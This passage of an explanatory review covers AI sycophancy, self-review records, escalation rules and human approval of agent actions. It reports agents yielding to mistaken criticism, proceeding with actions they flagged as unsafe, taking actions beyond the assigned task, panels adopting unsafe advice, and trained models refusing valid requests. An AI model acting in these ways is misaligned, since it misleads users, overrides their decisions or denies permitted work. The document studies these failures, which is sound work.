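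### A record written too late

The timing of the record mattered greatly when agents defended finished reports and calculations. Each of the five models handled the same 20 cases, 15 with a sound draft and mistaken criticism and five with a flawed draft and a valid correction.

| Method | Sound drafts spoiled | Flawed drafts fixed | Drafts that passed after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 58% |
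| Record written after the complaint | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 65% |
| Record written before the complaint | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 89% |

The late record used the same prompt and rule as the early one but achieved less than a quarter of the improvement. Bui explains that an agent that has already read the objection rationalises it and writes a weaker record that agrees with the critic. The early record is the method's best result because it prevented most false reversals and missed only one more correction than the other two arrangements. However, the test included only five flawed drafts, so it could easily fail to detect a moderate rise in missed corrections.

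An early record can still include a complaint from a previous turn as evidence. In one session, the agent had met all six goals and kept its work after a vague complaint. In its next record, however, it listed the work as needing revision and cited that complaint as evidence. This defeats the purpose of the method because it treats what the user said as a test result. After another complaint, the agent rewrote the code, which then no longer met five of the six goals.

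### What firmness costs

Telling a model to be stubborn makes it abandon fewer right answers, but mainly because it rejects more hints in general, including valid ones. Bui tested four increasingly insistent prompts on 476 hard exam questions. Half of the hints disputed a right answer and half identified a real mistake. As the prompts grew stronger, the models rejected more hints of both kinds.

Keeping a record worked slightly better on these questions. Balanced accuracy was 63.0% to 79.0% with the record, depending on the model, compared with 61.3% to 79.0% for the most stubborn prompt and 56.9% to 71.6% with no special instructions. The plain instruction to stand firm without new evidence scored 62.2% to 78.8%, and keeping a record improved on that by at most three points.

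The trade-off is clearer on 1,000 questions from SycEval. The table's shares of valid corrections accepted are calculated from the published false-reversal rates and balanced accuracies.

| Gemini model | False reversals, without → with record | Valid corrections accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 17.3% → 8.3% | 74% → 63% | 78.2% → 77.4% |
| 3.5 Flash | 9.4% → 5.4% | 64% → 46% | 77.4% → 70.2% |
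| 3.6 Flash | 10.8% → 5.8% | 69% → 52% | 79.1% → 73.1% |
| 3.8 Flash | 12.9% → 6.4% | 61% → 55% | 74.1% → 74.3% |
| 4.0 Argon | 8.5% → 3.6% | 44% → 35% | 67.5% → 65.8% |

False reversals fell by 40% to 60% in all five models. But every model also accepted fewer valid corrections, and balanced accuracy fell for four of them.

The loss was largest on financial questions, where the models' first answers were often wrong and most of the replies contained a useful hint. The four smaller models passed 66% to 74% of these tasks without a record and 20% to 52% with one, because they had recorded guesses and then stuck to them. Writing the record after the hint avoided this loss, and the three smaller models tested this way passed 66% to 78%. Recording first is therefore useful only if the agent has evidence to record, such as a test result or a date it has read in the court's order.

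Coding sessions gave mixed results for the same reason. When the user's complaints were mistaken, the record reduced needless edits for four of the five models. With the record, Gemini 3.8 Flash finished 14 of 20 tasks instead of 11, but three of the other models finished fewer. In sessions that mixed mistaken complaints with valid bug reports, Bui tried a version that writes the record only when the agent's confidence in its work is below 0.9. With this version, 3.8 Flash fixed 17 of 23 real bugs, up from 12 of 23. But across all four smaller models, the agents fixed 18 of 39 with this version and 25 of 45 without any record. The abstract's claim that this version fixes more real bugs than the baseline holds for 3.8 Flash but not for the four models combined.

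The method works better once the agent has finished and tested its code. In another experiment, a reviewer challenged one requirement of a submitted patch, and hidden tests determined whether the challenge was valid. Before the review, 1.9% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's patches passed, with or without a record. After it, 26.4% passed with the record and 13.5% without it. However, the agent still left more valid bug reports unaddressed with the record (10 of 26) than without it (4 of 24).

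### The strongest model gains least

Gemini 4.0 Argon, the strongest of the five, had less to gain because it gave in less often even without a record. Its false reversals in patch review fell from 9.9% to zero. It spoiled none of the 15 sound reports without a record and one with it, and the number of reports that passed after review fell from 19 to 18 of 20. These differences in the reports could easily be chance, but the model also did slightly worse on other measures. When a user challenged its answers to exam questions, the record prevented one false reversal in 80, but the number of correct final answers fell from 109 to 102 of 160. Its pass rate on the financial questions fell from 86% to 84%.

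A developer with a strong model would therefore need to test the method before adopting it, since it adds a model call to every turn. Bui, a researcher at Google, tested only Gemini models, in conversations with simulated users. The simulated users' mistaken complaints were mostly brief and named no failing case, whereas a real user may mix valid and mistaken points in one message. After correction for the number of tests, 25 of the 85 main comparisons remained statistically significant, including the reduction in false reversals in patch review and the higher pass rate for reports.

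The record can also help when no user is present. The agent drafts an answer, lists the claims it depends on, and checks the one it is least sure of. On 500 hard exam questions, this raised accuracy by 4.2 to 5.0 points for three smaller models and by 1.0 point for Argon. It also brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy. However, in a control experiment with 30 coding tasks, Argon solved 16 without reviewing its work or listing claims, 21 when it only reviewed its work, and 22 when it used the list of claims, so most of that improvement evidently came from reviewing.

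### Asking a copy that doesn't know who the user is

Writing a record early keeps the complaint out of the assessment. Another way is to ask a fresh copy of the model and hide the information that might bias it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tried this on 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates over cleaning. Every prompt contained both sides' full accounts. Only the labels and the order changed, so a fair judge would support the same party whichever account was labeled "my side".

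Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor GPT-4.1 was fair in this sense. Qwen leaned towards the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 did so on average, by 9.3 points on a log-odds scale where zero means the label makes no difference. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic moved it to −5.9, so it favoured the other party. Like the stubbornness prompts, the instruction changed which way the model leaned without making it better at judging the case.

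The researchers then gave each model the verdict of a copy that had read the same accounts under neutral labels such as "Person D's side". Qwen followed the copy in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%. This left much less sycophancy than any of the instructions did, but the models still followed the copy more often when its verdict favoured the user. GPT-4.1 did so in 83% of those cases, compared with 76% of the others. Christian and Mazor call this knowing sycophancy because the model has an unbiased verdict and doesn't follow it. The results clearly show the behaviour, but it is an inference that the model is aware of it.

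The models rarely asked a copy unprompted in these disputes, and when they did, they often gave it too little information. A working system would have to prepare the neutral version itself, which requires deciding in advance what counts as bias or evidence. This is easy in the court-filing case. The system can give a fresh copy the order without the user's message, ask what deadline the order sets, and compare the answer with the user's date. The system has to make the comparison because the copy can't detect a mistake without seeing the user's date. This check would also catch the error at the start, when there is no earlier record to consult.

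### Questioning a request before carrying it out

For requests that are unwise from the start, the simplest kind of internal review is to tell the agent to reflect. Shayegani and colleagues told their computer-use agents to pause before each step and consider the context and their past actions. GPT-4.1 then started on an undesirable course of action in 44.4% of tasks, down from 84.4%, and Claude Opus 4 in 21.1%, down from 63.3%. Other models improved less, and Qwen2.5-7B became slightly worse. Some agents noticed the problem but carried on. Claude Sonnet 4 observed that a request to reserve 20,000 gigabytes on a 54-gigabyte disk was unsafe and unrealistic, then went ahead because the user had asked for it.

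Permission to refuse also helps. When Chen and colleagues told the models that they could reject a request, GPT-4o rejected 31 of the 50 illogical drug requests and GPT-4 rejected 32. When the prompt also told them to recall the relevant facts, both rejected 47 and gave the right reason. For the weaker Llama3-8B, refusals without a correct explanation rose from 1 to 33 of 50, so it had become more willing to refuse without showing that it understood why. The researchers also point out that this kind of prompt doesn't scale, because someone has to know in advance which fact exposes the flaw.

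Chen and colleagues then trained two models on 300 examples of illogical requests and suitable refusals. Before training, GPT-4o-mini rejected 12 of 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs. Afterward it rejected all 100, but it also failed to comply with 5 of 20 valid requests. The trained Llama3-8B failed to comply with 8 of 20. Chen and colleagues describe this as a successful balance and note that the models explained their refusals. Twenty requests are too few for a precise estimate, but an assistant that turned down a quarter of reasonable requests would be very frustrating to use.

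None of these experiments includes a second agent whose only task is to question a request before the first agent acts. Two studies of agents working together show problems that such a design would have to avoid.

A reviewer that sees only part of a task may miss the harm in the whole. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave agents 300 computer tasks whose instructions were harmless but could lead to harm as the agents carried them out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone caused harm in at least one of three attempts on 73.0% of the tasks. When GPT-5 divided the work into parts and Claude carried them out, the figure rose to 92.7%. It was still about 91% with Claude in both roles, so the change of model doesn't explain the rise. Some of the difference may come from the step limit, which was 25 for the team and 15 for the single agent. Neither agent was a reviewer,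 but a reviewer that saw only one part would have the same trouble, because each part can look ordinary even when the whole task is unwise. Ding and colleagues also found that models mostly refuse within the first few steps and rarely reconsider later, which is a reason to check again just before any action with serious consequences.

The other danger is that a panel can abandon a sound judgement. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, gave models a mixture of safe and unsafe advice and asked for a recommendation. A model judging alone never adopted the unsafe advice. The researchers then set up panels of five and had three members argue for the unsafe advice. With three of the four models tested, the final judge adopted it every time. Adding an instruction to resist peer pressure did not solve the problem, because 81% of the judge's answers then came back in an unusable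 format.

A combination of measures cut the worst rate to 2% or less without increasing needless refusals. The judge settled on a verdict from the evidence before reading the discussion, the system removed the speakers' names and titles, and only new evidence could change the verdict. The early verdict resembles Bui's record, but it accounted for only part of the effect. In a separate comparison, unsafe adoption was 5% with all the measures and 16% without the early verdict, still far below 100%. The panels were also artificial, because the researchers told members which side to take. The result shows that a majority can overturn a safe judgement, but not how often such a majority would form by itself.

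Even an accurate reviewer would raise many needless objections, because most requests are sound. In an invented example, 20 of every 1,000 requests are unwise, and the reviewer objects to 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It raises 16 justified objections and 49 needless ones. If every objection led to a refusal, about three quarters of the refusals would be mistakes. If an objection only added a sentence to the reply, the same error rate would be tolerable. Jain proposes that each challenge name the goal or expectation at stake and include a way to resolve it, such as a quick test. That makes a needless objection easier for the user to dismiss.

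### What developers ask of their models

Published guidelines from Anthropic and OpenAI favour voicing a concern over refusing, and both reserve refusal for more serious cases. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, asks Claude to flag a course of action that seems mistaken while respecting the final decision of the person it works for. Claude may also propose an alternative, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, asked the model to note briefly and respectfully when an instruction seemed to conflict with the user's broader goals, and normally to go along with the user's wishes once they were confirmed.

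Voicing a concern protects the user only if they can respond before the model acts. In the experiments by Shayegani and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that opening the confidential files to everyone was insecure and recommended a safer setting. It added that the original command was the next step if the user still wanted it, but ran that command in the same turn. In the court-filing case, the assistant could safely return the list of decisions with a note about the deadline, because the user could still act on the note. If the user had asked it to enter 21 March in a shared calendar and cancel the earlier reminders, it would need to ask before doing so.

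## When should a disagreement be passed to a person?

A system should pass a disagreement to a person when the expected harm from a mistake outweighs the value of the person's time and the person can settle the question better than the system can. The first condition is hard to apply because overconfident models underestimate the chance of a mistake. The second is hard to meet because people who have to approve an AI's work often do so without checking it.

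### Look it up, ask or hand over

The table lists the possible steps roughly in order of cost:

| Step | Typical cost | What it could settle in the court-filing case |
|---|---|---|
| Look it up | Seconds and a small fee | Whether the third decision exists |
| Ask the user | An interruption | Whether the court granted an extension |
| Call a stronger model | More computation and some delay | Whether a genuine decision supports the argument |
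| Hand over to an expert | Professional fees, hours or days of delay | What to do if the deadline has already passed |

A call to a stronger model may cost only a few cents, which is less than a busy user's attention is worth. Gorbett and Jana suggest making that call when a second model assigns a low probability to the first model's answer. But if only the user has heard about an extension, no model can supply that fact, so the system also has to consider who could have the missing information.

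Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, worked out when an agent should stop looking for an answer and ask. Let *h* be the chance that the records contain the answer at all, and *s* the chance that one search finds it if they do. After *k* failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

*hs*(1 − *s*)^*k* / (1 − *h* + *h*(1 − *s*)^*k*)

If *h* is 60% and *s* is 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% for the second search and 14% for the third, because each failure is evidence that the answer isn't there. Eventually, asking a person becomes the better choice.

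An agent can also have good reason to ask a person before it has finished searching for the answer. It may have other work to do while it waits for a reply, or it can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. When one person supervises several agents, the best choice for each agent also depends on the questions that the others have waiting. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that took those questions into account cost 18% to 31% less on average than three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly, which is generous.

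### Chow's rule

The basic rule for choosing between answering and escalating goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input they were unsure about. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right, *L* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of a review. Answering without review has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *L*, so the system should escalate when

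(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

which is the same as *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*. If an error costs 50 and a review costs 5, the system should escalate whenever its confidence is below 90%. If an error costs 500, the threshold rises to 99%. If an error costs less than a review, escalating is never worthwhile.

The rule depends on the model's confidence being well calibrated. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in a group of answers but only 80% are right. Under the rule, it answers at an expected cost of 10 per case, even though a review would cost 5. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a smaller model that hands over to a stronger one when doing so has the higher expected value. The smaller model keeps updating its estimated chance of success, and in simulations the method failed when its estimates were badly calibrated.

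Escalation also trades the share of cases a system answers against its accuracy on those cases. In an invented set of 100 cases, a well-calibrated model is 98% confident in 60 answers, 85% confident in 20 and 50% confident in 20. An error counts as a loss of 50 and a review as a loss of 5, and the reviewer is always right.

| Cases the system answers | Accuracy on them | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total cost |
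|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 85.8% | 710 | 0 | 710 |
| The 80 with at least 85% confidence | 94.8% | 210 | 100 | 310 |
| The 60 with 98% confidence | 98.0% | 60 | 200 | 260 |
| None | – | 0 | 500 | 500 |

Chow's threshold of 90% has the lowest cost of these policies. The model is the same in every row, but its accuracy ranges from 86% to 98%, so an accuracy figure for a system that escalates is of little use without the share of cases the system answered.

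### Conformal Social Choice

A debate that ends in agreement seems to leave nothing to escalate, even if the agreed answer is wrong. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, add a decision step after the debate to catch such cases. They call the method Conformal Social Choice. It works as follows:

1. Three different models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) answer a multiple-choice question over four rounds, reading one another's reasoning from the second round on. In every round, each model states a probability for every option.
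2. The system averages the three models' probabilities for each option.
3. To set a threshold, the developers run the same debate in advance on questions with known answers and record the average probability that each right answer received. They choose a threshold that about 95% of those right answers reach.
4. For a new question, the system makes a shortlist of all the options that reach the threshold. If there is exactly one, it acts on it. Otherwise it escalates.

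Suppose the threshold is 0.25. If the two leading options have averages of 0.62 and 0.30, both reach it and the case goes to a person, even though one option is well ahead. If the averages are 0.85 and 0.10, only one reaches it, and the system answers.

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the method on 4,158 questions in eight subjects from MMLU-Pro, which gives ten options per question. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions and ended up unanimously wrong on 469 of them (23.9%). Including questions they had agreed on from the start, they were unanimously wrong on 586. In 81.9% of these 586 cases, the final shortlist contained more than one option, so the system would have flagged the answer for review.

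It would also have flagged 31.9% of the 3,434 cases in which all three models agreed on the right answer. That is about 1,095 needless reviews against 480 useful ones, so roughly seven in ten of the flagged unanimous answers were right. About 4% of the unanimous answers it did not flag were wrong, compared with 15% of all unanimous answers.

Escalation varied greatly by subject. In the next table, the system stops the debate once the shortlist has one option, except in the last column, which shows a simpler system that stops once the models agree. Both accuracy columns leave out cases settled only in the last round.

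| Subject | Share escalated | Accuracy when the system acts | Accuracy when it stops at agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 93.8% | 90.0% | 67.9% |
| Health | 65.8% | 93.0% | 84.8% |
| Engineering | 47.4% | 95.5% | 82.6% |
| Psychology | 45.9% | 94.7% | 83.7% |
| Economics | 26.1% | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| Chemistry | 21.2% | 96.8% | 90.0% |
| Physics | 12.8% | 95.7% | 90.9% |
| Mathematics | 1.8% | 94.6% | 94.9% |

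On law questions, the models often gave a wrong answer so much probability that the right one received almost none. By the last round, the threshold had to fall to about 0.003 to keep 95% of right answers on the shortlist. The average shortlist then contained 6.9 of the ten options, so a lawyer who received it would learn little beyond the original question.

In mathematics, by contrast, the method flagged only 4 of the 35 wrong consensuses. The models were already right about 94% of the time, so the method could come close to its 95% target while acting on nearly everything. A 95% target allows one error in twenty cases, so the method lets most errors through when the models' error rate is already about that low.

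### What the guarantee covers

The method mathematically guarantees that the shortlist will include the right answer at least 95% of the time, on average over many questions, if the new questions come from the same source as the ones used to set the threshold. The guarantee doesn't require the models to be well calibrated. In the tests, the shortlist included the right answer 93.0% to 97.6% of the time, depending on the subject and round.

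The guarantee does not mean that the system is right 95% of the time when it acts alone. In law, it was right in 90.0% of those cases. The guarantee also does not apply to individual questions or types of question, or to questions that differ from the earlier ones, such as those on next year's exam. It holds only if the developers fix the number of rounds in advance. The system in the table above stops at the first single-option shortlist, so the guarantee does not cover those results.

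A stricter target can make the method useless. When Wang, Xie and colleagues set the target at 99% instead of 95%, the average shortlist in law grew to 9.2 of ten options. Debate contributed to this because the models became more confident over the rounds, even when they were wrong, and their confident mistakes pushed the threshold towards zero.

Acting only on single-option shortlists makes the answers more accurate by passing on the difficult cases, without improving the reasoning. Wang, Xie and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the gain a selection effect. Someone still has to solve the difficult cases, and the experiment did not test how well a person would do with the shortlist.

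Simpler rules chose which cases to escalate about as well as the conformal method. One escalated whenever the leading option's average was below 0.95. It flagged 79.4% of the wrong consensuses and 26.8% of the right ones, so it caught slightly fewer errors than the conformal method but raised fewer false alarms. Two other rules, with thresholds tuned on known questions, caught about 80% of the errors but raised slightly more false alarms than the conformal method. A developer who only needs a yes-or-no decision can therefore use a plain confidence threshold. The conformal method adds the guarantee and the shortlist, and the shortlist helps a reviewer when it contains few options.

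It also needs a fixed list of options. The deadline in the court-filing case meets this requirement because there are two candidate dates, but the invented decision doesn't, because nobody can list every decision a model might name.

### Do agents ask at the right moments?

An assistant working as an agent often discovers halfway through a task that information it needs is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) test whether agents then ask for it in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 programming and database tasks and built three to five gaps into each. A request might ask for the number of "quick pit stops", for example, without defining "quick". They kept a task only if agents could hardly ever solve it without asking. A language model plays the human and gives the missing fact only when asked about one of the gaps.

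The benchmark scores questions by F1, as Song did for reviewers. Here precision is the share of questions that address a gap, and recall is the share of gaps the agent asked about. An agent that asks 50 questions and covers four of five gaps scores only 14.5%.

The models of early 2026 did badly when they had to ask for missing information. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the information, but 39.3% when it had to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%, mainly because it asked about only 14% of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59% of them, but almost two thirds of its questions did not address a gap. No model solved more than 9.4% of the programming tasks when it had to ask.

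Newer models do far better in Scale Labs' December 2026 ranking, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3, while Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3. These scores appear to be the percentage of tasks solved, because nearly all correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300. They aren't directly comparable with the earlier results, in which Opus 4.6 solved about 24% overall, but within the ranking the best models solve about twice as many tasks as the best model of the spring. The ranking doesn't show whether the remaining failures come from questions the models never asked or from mistakes in the work itself.

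Agents also have to ask early enough. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it when the agent was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. The table shows the chance of at least one success in three attempts for the set of tasks where timing mattered most.

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Known from the start |
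|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Which data to use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that questions about the goal lose nearly all their value after the first tenth of the work, whereas questions about data remain useful until about halfway. The contrast is weaker than this suggests, because at the 30% mark both kinds of information had kept about a quarter of the benefit they had at 10%. The results show most clearly that late answers help very little, and data supplied at 90% left agents worse off than if they had never received it. Some of these averages come from only a few tasks, so small differences between them mean little.

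An agent can't ask everything at the start, however. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without tools for exploring the database, it asked about only 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore. Most gaps became visible only once the work had begun. A sensible agent would therefore settle the goal first, explore before committing to an approach, and ask again if it finds a conflict. The models that Gulati and colleagues tested did not do this by default. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, on average about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

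Data from real use fit this picture only loosely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stops before a task is finished. The most common reasons were:

- to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%)
- to collect diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- to ask for missing passwords or access (12%)
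- to get approval before acting (11%)

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, but Anthropic cautions that it may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude also classified the reasons for its questions itself, and nobody measured how many necessary questions it failed to ask.

### Do people decide well when asked?

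According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

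The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own code. Anthropic also published the figures to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check. Developers protecting their own projects may do better than 13.6%, but the fall from 17% to 5% suggests that each extra prompt makes the next one less effective.

Developers say they are more careful than this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

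People outside the software industry also approve actions they never requested. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time. Among these participants, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful, but 35% let it read private messages and 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

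Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, publishing, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task, so "ask" protected them only when they were prepared to say no. They may have felt that having a rule made them safe. The comparison with the other group isn't exact, because this group saw only the requests that their own rules sent back to them.

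People approve so much partly to avoid effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as AI and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. Approval prompts can also be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative. Such prompts show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

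Experts may be better at checking AI output in their own field. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found people relying too much on AI and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. A lawyer who reviews a filing in her own field is therefore probably a better check than these approval figures suggest. Users of Claude Code also reject 39% of the plans it presents, so people can be critical when judging a whole approach rather than one command among hundreds.

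Chow's rule needs an adjustment for a reviewer who misses errors. If the reviewer catches a share *d* of them and never spoils a right answer, escalation pays only when

(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

With the earlier costs of 50 and 5, a perfect reviewer is worth consulting when the system's confidence is below 90%, and a reviewer who catches half of the errors is worth consulting when it is below 80%. For a reviewer who catches 13.6%, the threshold falls to about 26%, and at such low confidence the system would do better to abstain or look for evidence. Escalating more cases can lower the catch rate *d* because people stop reading, so a system that escalates everything may get less protection than one that escalates rarely.

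### When the only reviewer made the mistake

A company can send a disputed case to someone who had no part in it. A consumer assistant can usually ask only its user, who may be the source of the error. In the court-filing case, the user believes the deadline is 21 March. If the assistant asks "Shall I continue with 21 March?", the user will probably say yes, and the system will then treat the mistake as confirmed. None of the studies above tested whether people notice an error in their own request. Yan's participants had more chance of noticing a problem, because the assistant had overstepped, but they still approved many of its actions.

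The assistant can make a correction more likely by asking for information instead of consent. For example, the user can't answer "Has the court changed the deadline since this order?" by repeating the original belief. The assistant could also ask the user to read the date from the order before it gives its own reading. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to decide before seeing it, and that explanations can make people rely on an AI too much but reduce this when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. The user can check one quoted line from the order more easily than a page of argument about procedural rules.

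Asking for details also helps when the user's objection is vague. In Bui's method, the agent asks which case failed before it changes anything. If the user can't settle the matter, the assistant can name someone who can, such as the court clerk or a lawyer. It should not contact that person on its own initiative, because the legal case is the user's private business.

Until somebody settles the question, the assistant can act on whichever answer would do less harm if it were wrong. If it works towards 12 March and the real deadline is 21 March, the user loses nine days of preparation, but the opposite mistake could lose them the case. So even if the assistant thinks an extension is quite likely, it should treat 12 March as the deadline for now and tell the user that it is doing so.

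### What a useful handover contains

A person can decide quickly and well only if the handover includes what they need. It can be much shorter than the two full reports and summary that Microsoft's Council produces. It should contain:

- the question that the person has to answer, in one sentence
- the options that are still open
- the evidence for each option, with a link or quotation that the person can check
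- the exact point in dispute, and what the system has already tried
- what will happen under each option, and whether anyone can undo it
- what the system will do if nobody replies

The assistant can raise the deadline conflict in a few lines: "The filing deadline is 12 March in the scheduling order you pasted, but 21 March in your message. The documents don't mention an extension. Has the court granted one? Until you reply, I'll use 12 March in the draft and leave your calendar unchanged."

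The message leaves out the debate that led to it. A reviewer doesn't need to know that two of three models favoured 12 March, since that would invite them to side with the majority when they could read the order instead. Disagreement among the models matters more when no document can settle the question. The handover should then give the strongest reason for each side in the same format, so that the layout doesn't favour one answer.

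Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval requests show an action's consequences and whether it is reversible. They also recommend letting users distinguish rejecting a single action from rejecting the whole approach. If a user refuses to let an agent delete one file, the refusal should make clear whether the agent may delete a different file or should stop deleting things altogether. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just have been tired of clicking.

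Finally, the person's answer has to affect what the agent does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, where the agent can still carry out an action the reviewer has rejected, from an effective gate, which enforces the decision at the point where the action happens. Jarmak also points out that a reviewer may look ineffective only because the interface hid the evidence. A developer can test for both problems by planting a known error, such as a wrong date, and checking whether the reviewer could have seen it and whether a refusal leaves the calendar unchanged.
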